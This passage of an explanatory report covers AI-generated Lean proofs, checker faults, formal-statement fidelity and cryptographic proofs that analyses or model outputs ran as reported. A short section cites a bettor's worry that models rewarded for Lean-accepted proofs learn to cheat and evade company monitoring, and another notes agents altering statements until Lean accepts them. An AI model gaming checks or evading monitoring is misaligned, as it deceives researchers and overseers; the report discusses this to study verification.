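It emerged two days later that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more faults. The system found several, which Lean's developers have since corrected, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that an independent checker can reject a faulty proof that the official kernel would accept. It differs slightly from the case Paulson asked for, because an AI system found the faults by searching and nobody had used them in a published proof.

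The argument about the size of the kernel is harder to answer. Anyone who writes an independent checker for Lean has to implement the same complicated rules and may copy a mistake. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because Mario Carneiro had copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types.

### A bet on the next false proof

The Collatz disproof lasted three days before someone reduced it to a contradiction, and its conclusion was surprising enough to make readers suspicious. Two people who work with formal methods have since bet $256 on whether someone will post a flawed proof that is harder to expose within a year. It must be an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result, pass comparator, and take at least two experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose. The flaw can be a fault in Lean or a subtle mistake in the formal statement.

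The bettor who expects this to happen points out that AI companies reward models in training for proofs that Lean accepts. Models rewarded for passing a test have often learned to cheat on it, and one that learned to get past both Lean and the company's own monitoring could probably fool many people too.

The other bettor reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative and also expects more faults and cheating. But an exploit has to do something unusual somewhere, and Lean programmers can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. The exported proof is also plain data, so it can't run code or change what the inspector sees.

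Even this bettor worries about a small exploit inside a very large proof, because there would be so much to search. The terms of the bet also have a gap, since a false proof that nobody ever exposed would count as a win for the person who bet against it.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function is zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread among the whole numbers.

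Alpöge found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he published a four-page statement with the code but no written proof, because a full one would have been unreadable. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, which Lean calls modules (HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026)). Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish and would learn very little.

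Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles (meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors), whether the code proves exactly the formal statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Even compiling can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from the company.

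On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement that answered yes to the first three questions and no to the last. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints it in full. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge had not chosen the wording. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem's statement matched Mathlib's exactly. Several checkers, including Lean's official kernel, then accepted the exported proof. These checkers worked on plain data, so any harmful code in Alpöge's files could not have affected them.

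Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own record of the checks. He compiled all 175,187 modules and ran several checkers. When lean4lean checked the modules one by one, it stopped at five after reaching a step limit, then accepted them once he raised the limit. He also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out hidden assumptions and results that the kernel took from compiled code, since those would show up as extra axioms. He told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*.

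*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland was still waiting for the official kernel to finish checking the complete exported proof. The joint statement already listed that kernel among the checkers that had accepted the proof, so others had presumably finished the run before him. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors (Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026)).

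### Checkers that come with a proof

Agreement among checkers is more convincing if some of them cannot be wrong in the way that Lean's kernel and nanoda were in July. The joint statement describes only two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, as having a complete formal proof of correctness. Press reports often hide this difference by listing them all as independent checkers.

| Checker | Formal proof that it accepts nothing false | Verdict on the Riemann proof |
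|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | none reported | accepted |
| nanoda | none reported | accepted in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | for parts of the program | accepted |
| con-leche | yes, relative to set theory | accepted in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | yes, relative to set theory | accepted |

In August the correctness proof for lean4lean did not yet cover inductive types, where the fault was. De Moura expects that trying to complete the proof would have exposed the mistake. A checker whose correctness had been fully proved could not have accepted the contradiction that Gopinathan extracted from the Collatz disproof.

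The words "relative to set theory" mean that the guarantee holds if set theory is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Lean's logic is slightly stronger than the set theory that mathematicians normally use, so it could in principle contain a contradiction even if set theory doesn't. The two checkers were meant to address this possibility. A contradiction in set theory itself would also undermine other mathematics that depends on it, well beyond this proof about prime numbers.

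Another program also has to check the proofs about con-leche and con-ron, and a computer has to run the checkers correctly. *Type Checking in Lean 4* includes the operating system and the hardware among the things a user trusts. A hardware failure is unlikely here, because many people got the same results on different machines. For the Riemann proof to be invalid, the official kernel, nanoda and the third-party checkers would all have to have wrongly accepted it, and the correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron would have to be mistaken. By comparison, two programs wrongly accepted the Collatz disproof, and one of them was out of date.

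### What the Clay Institute has decided

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)). The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, has since told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided what to do. The delay therefore doesn't indicate doubt about the proof. Part of the difficulty is deciding who deserves credit when a person steered the work and an AI system supplied the crucial steps.

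### Proofs that no person understands

The question of whether to accept a proof that no person can follow is older than Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof required a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the theorem means changing the concept of proof.

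1. Mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, to be expressible in a formal system, and to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it is right.
2. Nobody has surveyed the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. People believe that part because they believe that the machine and its program worked properly, and their evidence for this comes from experience.
4. So mathematicians who accept the theorem accept that mathematical knowledge can rest partly on experiment.

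Tymoczko imagined a community that trusts a genius called Simon so completely that "Simon says" becomes an acceptable step in a proof, and asked how appealing to a computer differs from this. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey proofs to check them. On this view, a machine adds another way to check proofs without changing what counts as one.

Tymoczko's third step seems right, and it also applies to the Riemann proof. The Collatz case is a reminder that experience can show a checker to be unreliable. But the comparison with Simon fits Claude better than it fits Lean. Nobody was asked to accept the Riemann hypothesis on Claude's authority. The rules of Lean's kernel are public, so other people can write checkers that follow them, and con-leche and con-ron come with a proof that they do so correctly. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a program written only for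 the four-color theorem. Georges Gonthier removed this weakness in 2005 with a formal proof that also covers the checking program.

In 1979, the year of Tymoczko's article, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis observed that theorems are supposed to be provable by formal deduction, but that "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place or ever will". Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes them before presenting case studies in which writing formal proofs was practical. In 1979 people usually understood a proof that nobody had formalised, whereas the Riemann proof is a complete formal deduction that nobody can survey.

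The Kepler conjecture is an intermediate case. Thomas Hales's later formal proof verified the computer calculations that had left the referees only 99% certain. By then mathematicians could already discuss the proof's overall strategy, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis the certainty came first and there was hardly any strategy to discuss.

Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof. He wrote in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", and he plans to learn the argument and write it up properly. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). Alex Kontorovich thinks that a proof that satisfies a computer, which is "way pickier than I am", will very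 probably satisfy him too, but that he still has to do the work of understanding it (HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*).

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further and denies that the proof is mathematics. She compares it to inventing a helicopter that can fly to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph of engineering but not mountaineering. Cheng is surely right that having the proof doesn't mean people understand the mathematics, but some people only need the result. Number theorists have proved many theorems by assuming a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers that version for one important family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider classes that some theorems need. Theorems that need only the Dirichlet version now hold without the assumption, and people can use them without understanding the proof.

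Rubinstein has already circulated a draft that explains the methods in the proof. Such work can also add a little evidence that the proof is correct, because a number theorist who reconstructs the argument on paper doesn't rely on the rules and exported file shared by all the programs that accepted it.

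## Does the formal statement say what was claimed

Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so Levent Alpöge could not have proved the wrong thing without someone noticing. Most human-AI teams don't have this advantage, because an AI system writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Statement fidelity is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the claim in ordinary language. A proof checker checks the proof only against the formal statement, so it can't detect a mistranslation.

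### True theorems about something else

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI system translates it into Lean and defines a prime as a number that can be divided by 1 and by itself, leaving out the word "only". Every number meets this definition, so the formal statement means only that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers, as in 4 = 1 + 3. Lean would accept a very short proof of this theorem, which would be true but have nothing to do with primes.

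A missing assumption can have the same effect. In a post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard shows Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and a team trying to prove it would probably find the mistake. An AI system allowed to prove or disprove it would find a disproof at once, and someone summarizing the result carelessly could then report that a computer had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

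If nothing can meet a theorem's conditions, the theorem is true whatever it concludes. For example, it is true that every even prime above 2 ends in 7, because there are no such primes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found this fault in an early version of CombiBench, a set of problems for testing theorem-proving systems. One entry required a sequence to have no period shorter than N, but as the entry was coded, a shorter period always existed. Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion from those conditions.

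Other mismatches come from Lean's conventions. Lean gives every expression a value, so a number divided by zero is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) prove in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* that engineers can recover an unknown parameter by dividing a system's output by its input. With an input of zero, Lean's estimate would be 0 whatever the parameter was, so they had to assume explicitly that the input isn't zero.

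Formalisation can also reveal errors in the original wording. Mejari and colleagues found that a textbook lemma about filtering noise holds only with probability 1, although its wording may suggest that it holds for every possible sequence of noise. A translator who finds such an error has to either reproduce it or correct it, and readers need to know which.

### Why no program can settle the question in general

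The simplest obstacle is that the intended meaning isn't in the Lean file. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine an AI system that should translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements can be proved, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong one.

Comparing the formal statement with the original sentence doesn't always help either, because the sentence may be ambiguous. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about "density", a word with several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and it was still open under a third.

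Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program could always recognise when a faithful translation exists. Their example is a textbook author who chooses an equation containing a number n and some other unknowns. The author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark only makes sense if N exists. They show that no program can determine whether N exists for every such equation, even with a device that could tell whether any given program stops.

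Lean doesn't expose the problem. The equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so N doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a collection returns 0 when the collection is empty. A natural-looking translation therefore sets r to 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

This result rules out a program that is right about every text, but people can't do that either. It doesn't show that programs must fail on ordinary theorems, whose definitions rarely contain an unsolvable problem. In practice, ambiguity and mistranslation are the larger problems.

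### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Checking that a formal statement says what was claimed is usually a much smaller job than checking a proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof of hundreds of pages. Once Lean has checked the proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem. Anthropic's formal proof has 13 million lines. Buzzard's faulty version of the statement fits on two, and he thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the error.

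Some statements are much longer. Mathlib doesn't yet contain all the concepts needed for the Hodge conjecture, so a proposed Lean version of the statement relies on more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, probably because a wrong definition would usually leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. This reasoning does not apply to the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture, where the mistake made the theorem easier to prove.

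It also matters whether the claim was known beforehand. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion opened by Rute (2025), Timothy Chow writes that experts can agree on a formal statement of a famous conjecture before anyone has a proof. For a lemma in someone's preprint, a referee has to compare the author's Lean with the author's prose, which Chow thinks is very hard for an average referee.

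### Buzzard's four questions

The Lean and Mathlib communities answered these questions about the Riemann proof. The table adds a test for each, and the Riemann proof went through the tests for the third and fourth.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the claim? | Read the statement and any definitions it uses that are not in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Build the whole project in a sandbox on a large enough computer |
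| Does the code prove exactly that statement? | Compare it with a separately written copy and list the axioms |
| Does the code exploit a fault in Lean? | Recheck the exported proof with several up-to-date checkers |

In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to believe that the tests would fail, but for many of the papers nobody has carried them out.

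*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the proposition that Lean checked, the theorem in the paper, and the announced achievement, which can differ even when all three are true. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one such counterexample, while the six papers claim infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the larger claim rests on the written proofs. Conversely, *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes an October result on algebras built from groups, where the Lean code covers a case that the paper's argument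 doesn't.

### What Comparator checks

Comparator, which the Lean manual recommends for proofs that might be malicious, answers Buzzard's third question automatically. It compares the submission with a trusted file containing a statement that a person has written or approved. It also builds the submission in a sandbox and rechecks the finished proof.

1. The submitted theorem must have the identical statement.
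2. Every definition on which the statement depends must be identical too.
3. The proof may use no axiom beyond Lean's standard three, a rule that also excludes proofs with gaps.

In the Goldbach example, the trusted file would use Mathlib's definition of a prime. A submission that redefined primes would fail the second test, even if its theorem looked the same.

These tests can't show that the trusted statement is right. If one AI system writes both the trusted file and the proof, Comparator only confirms that the two are consistent with each other. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator to test AI systems on 68 conjectures from Erdős's problems. They took 50 of the statements from Google DeepMind's public collection and had software translate the other 18. Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, reviewed each translation against the original. Lean's public benchmark also has people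 review each problem before Comparator checks any solutions.

### How often translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how well eight AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10. The best system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and see Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 198 compiled, but only 131 passed both judges. Three human reviewers examined the other 67 that compiled, and a majority judged 54 of them unfaithful. At least 27% of the system's translations that Lean accepted were therefore unfaithful.

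Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the fidelity test. An agent that revises a statement until Lean accepts it can change the statement's meaning.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it had only one attempt. It rejected 54 of the newer models' compiling translations, but when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these, they found the translation at fault in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore judging some of its own work. The textbook statements are also easier to translate than research claims, which often need definitions that Mathlib lacks.

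AI judges have failed badly on a larger project. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the fidelity checks. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at one book for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements. He could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error.

Mistakes can also survive in collections that researchers have used for years. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and in 398 cases they supplied a machine-checked proof of the fault, such as a counterexample. The versions share many problems and some findings are false alarms, so these numbers are not error rates. In one case the error came from the textbook. Its formula was supposed to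 give every whole-number solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, but it had two variables swapped and fails for x = 0 and y = 1. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the problems, they found that the faults had raised some provers' scores and lowered others.

### The Connes rigidity conjecture

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build a von Neumann algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens if the groups meet two conditions. The first, ICC, requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, which are its counterparts within the group. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), is a technical form of rigidity.

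On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample with 37,000 lines of Lean code. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026) reports that J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas replied the next day with a paper arguing that one of OpenAI's groups meets neither condition. Nielsen suggested that the code might define property (T) wrongly, that a proof about part of the group might have been applied to all of it, or that the group in the code might not be the one OpenAI described. Nielsen did not claim that Lean had accepted an invalid step, and also wrote the objections as Lean proofs.

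If Lean's logic is consistent and its kernel made no mistake, Lean can't have proved both that a group has property (T) and that the same group lacks it. OpenAI's proof and Nielsen's must therefore be about different groups or use different definitions. The mistake could equally be OpenAI's or Nielsen's, since both had to translate a written description into Lean. Comparing the definitions in the two files would settle it, and Nielsen's paper helps by listing where each object appears in OpenAI's code.

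The conjecture itself turned out to be false. With some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity*, independently constructed two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. Nielsen's abstract still included the claim that the conjecture "remains open" when theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted it on the social network Mathstodon on 13 September. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, lists the conjecture as disproved.

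OpenAI claimed an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra, and Zhou's result confirms only part of that. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the stronger theorem still depends on OpenAI's proof. Their audit includes one assessment of that proof, which found the construction sound and raised mainly points of notation and exposition. Given this assessment and the Lean proof, Nielsen's objection is probably wrong, but anyone who wants to use the infinite family would do well to read the definitions first.

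Critics can also get the statement wrong. In the same project, an early audit reported an error in another of OpenAI's August results, on quantum information. But the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the project withdrew it after someone looked at the typeset page.

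### The two Navier–Stokes proofs

The dispute over OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is about the proof, not the statement. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof in September 2026, and Bastounis and colleagues asked whether the Lean proof follows the written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem either way.

They illustrate the difference with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but their written proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, whereas the original expression gives 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check of the written one would have trusted a wrong argument.

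They found two differences between OpenAI's written and Lean proofs. One step of the written proof bounds the derivatives of a function, which measure how fast it changes, using four more derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses five more. The functions are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, so the weaker bound can still be enough for the final result. The Lean proof also uses a different argument for a bound involving the fluid's pressure, and the resulting formula contains an additional quantity.

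Such differences are to be expected when an AI system revises a translation until Lean accepts it, because Lean checks only whether the final theorem follows. If a step in the written proof is wrong or hard to formalise, the system can satisfy Lean by proving the theorem another way. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid the problem, since someone would then have to check that translation.

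Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI has replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. That is plausible, but it supports the main point, because Lean would have checked only one of them. The written proof would then need ordinary peer review, as Bastounis and colleagues recommend.

This hardly matters to someone who only needs the theorem, but it does matter to a mathematician who takes the four-derivative bound from the paper and uses it elsewhere, because the Lean theorems that Bastounis and colleagues examined don't establish that bound. It also matters to people who want to learn from the proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". Mathematicians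 told NPR that they believe the paper is technically correct but have learned very little from it so far.

AI systems can help find the differences. Bastounis and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra each of the two passages, and it pointed to the relevant lines of the paper and the code in about three minutes. A person can check a specific discrepancy like this, although the researchers describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

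Checking a formal statement against the written claim is easier if whoever publishes the proofs records the differences. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table that matches statements in the paper to the Lean code that proves them. It notes, for example, that one formal definition requires a degree of at least 7 where the paper requires 5, which is harmless because every random graph in the paper has a larger degree. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) has no such table for its main theorem, but it says that the formal proof differs from the written one at some steps.

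## Proving that an analysis was run as reported

Most findings in medicine and the social sciences are numbers that a script produced from data. Other researchers often can't rerun the script because the data aren't available, as the SCORE teams found. Hospitals, for example, often can't release patient records. With cryptography, the team can instead publish a short proof that its script, run on its data, gave the reported number. Other people can check the proof without seeing the data or rerunning the script.

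### Fixing the data in advance

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The simplest kind uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint. If a team publishes the fingerprint of its data, anyone who later receives the data can tell whether the team has altered them since.

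A fingerprint can reveal a file's contents if the file has few possible versions. If a file contains only a patient's name and the result of a yes-or-no test, an outsider who knows the name can compute the fingerprints of both possible files and see which one matches. The team prevents this by adding a long secret random number, called a salt, to the file before hashing it.

Commitments are useful even without a proof. Mario Rodríguez Mestre's group in Copenhagen, which says it found the same enzyme system as Anthropic's agents, could have published the fingerprint of its notes in 2022 and the notes themselves later. That would have shown that the notes existed in 2022 without revealing their contents at the time.

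### Proving a result from private patient records

Suppose a human-AI team studies 2,000 patients, half of whom took a drug. It reports that 14% of the treated patients returned to hospital within a month, compared with 26% of the others. The team can't release the records, so it does the following:

1. It salts and hashes each patient's record, hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last fingerprint its root. The team publishes the root and the script before it analyses anything.
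2. It runs the script inside proving software, which keeps every intermediate value. The software also recomputes the root from the records, so the team can't substitute other data.
3. The software rewrites the list of values in an error-correcting form, as in a probabilistically checkable proof, so that one wrong step would show up almost everywhere. It then commits to the rewritten list with a second Merkle tree.
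4. It hashes the second root to choose the places in the list that readers will check.
5. The team publishes the values at those places, with the few fingerprints that connect them to the second root. Readers test whether the values satisfy the equations that the script's steps must obey.

The fourth step, called the Fiat–Shamir method, replaces a verifier who tosses coins. It lets the team write one proof for all readers, but it also lets the team see which places the readers will check. A dishonest team that dislikes the selection can change a salt to get a new root, and therefore a new selection, as often as it likes. The soundness error (the chance that a false claim passes) must therefore be so small that a false claim is unlikely to pass even after an enormous number of attempts. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the interactive form of a proof system for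 language models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that reduces the work by proving only a few blocks of a model's computation. That system needs random numbers from an outside source, because a cheat could search for a favourable selection of blocks in 12.5 milliseconds, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

Such a proof is succinct, meaning that it is far shorter than a record of the computation and takes far less work to check than to produce. It is also zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The software achieves this by mixing random numbers into the list, so the published values look random. Formally, this means that someone who had never seen the data could have produced values that look the same.

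A zero-knowledge proof doesn't reveal the underlying data, but the reported numbers can reveal some of it. If the team proves the average age of 2,000 patients and later that of 1,999 of them, anyone can work out the age of the missing patient. Researchers can add random noise to the answers, but they then have to show that they didn't choose the noise to favor a particular result. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), each participant commits to their data and their share of the random numbers before the server reveals its own share.

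*CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) is a system of this kind for clinical studies. Each point in its Merkle trees combines the data below it as well as the fingerprints. In the drug study, each point could hold the number of treated patients below it who returned to hospital, and the root would hold the total for the whole study. A patient can get a receipt showing that a particular analysis used their record, or proof that it didn't. In an ordinary Merkle tree with 2,000 patients, the receipt needs about 11 fingerprints. Shahid and colleagues demonstrated the system on simulated Huntington's disease patients and on published HIV measurements, using two standard hypothesis tests and logistic regression.

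### What the proofs cost

Most statistical analyses are small enough that computing power shouldn't be the main obstacle to proving they were run as reported. A linear regression with 2,000 patients and 20 variables takes about half a million multiplications. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a run of the small language model GPT-2 on 16 tokens (pieces of text) took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads. That run involves roughly two billion multiplications, about 4,000 times as many as the regression. Even if proving the regression took a hundred times longer per multiplication, it would take only a few seconds.

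Hashing the records could take more computation than the regression. In Solberg's system, one step of the hash function takes 5,344 values, so hashing 2,000 short records into a tree would take about 20 million values. One graphics processor could prove this in a fraction of a second. The harder part is rewriting a script into a form the proving software accepts, as Shahid and colleagues had to do for each of their tests.

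Proving the work of a large language model takes much more computation. Suppose the team also had a model read 10,000 abstracts of clinical trials and label each one. A reader may want proof that the named model produced the labels rather than a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and then prove that this model produced a given reply. The table compares FlashProve with three other systems from September and November 2026.

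| Source | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | the next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 17 to 21 seconds | yes |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | a prompt and its whole reply, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds | no |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B, 70 billion | 5 of 163 blocks | 1,259 seconds | 46 seconds | no |
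| Song | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | a random sample of blocks and tokens | 450 seconds | 11 seconds | by design, but part of the security proof is missing |

Proving that a model produced a given output has quickly become faster and cheaper. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, although the proof is about 141 megabytes.

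Every system except Song's requires the model to run in whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results can change slightly with the hardware and the way the work is grouped. Converting the model to whole numbers changes its output. Solberg's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a test text, and its score on a general knowledge test was 81.8%, down from the original's 83.2%. If a team used the ordinary model for its analysis and the whole-number version for the proof, the proof would cover a different computation from the one that produced its results.

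Song instead checks the ordinary computation to within a rounding tolerance, at randomly chosen blocks. By default, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. If half is wrong, 105 random blocks all miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a provider that cheats 2⁶⁴ times has at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of ever passing. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth takes 691 blocks, and the work rises roughly in proportion. This would catch a provider that used a cheaper model throughout, but it would be a poor check on a scientific analysis, where one altered label might matter.

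### Rerunning the code and trusted hardware

If the weights and the abstracts are public, rerunning the model takes far less computing time than proving the original run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a proving speed of 110 tokens per second. At that speed, proving 10,000 labels from abstracts of 1,024 tokens would take one graphics processor about 26 hours. Checking all the proofs would take another 47 hours on a 24-thread processor. Anthropic measured a proving overhead of 72 to 94 times, so running the model again would take about 20 minutes of graphics processor time. A proof becomes worthwhile when the model's owner won't release the weights.

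Trusted hardware is a processor with a sealed area that outsiders, including the machine's owner, are not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement about which program it ran. Song cites measurements in which using this hardware reduced an AI server's speed by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But readers have to trust the manufacturer's keys and software and the chip's resistance to attack. NVIDIA's description of the feature excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This matters in research because the team making the claim usually owns the machine.

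| | Rerunning | Trusted hardware | Succinct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader needs | the data and the script | the chip's signed statement | the root, the script and the proof |
| What a reader has to trust | that the data are the ones the team used | the manufacturer, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | the hash function and the checking program |
| Extra computing for an AI model | about as much as the original run | about 3% to 15% | about 40 to 95 times the original run |

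There also has to be reason to trust the checking program. Anthropic's team proved in Lean that its protocol is sound and wrote a slow Lean verifier to test the fast one against. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

### What a valid proof leaves open

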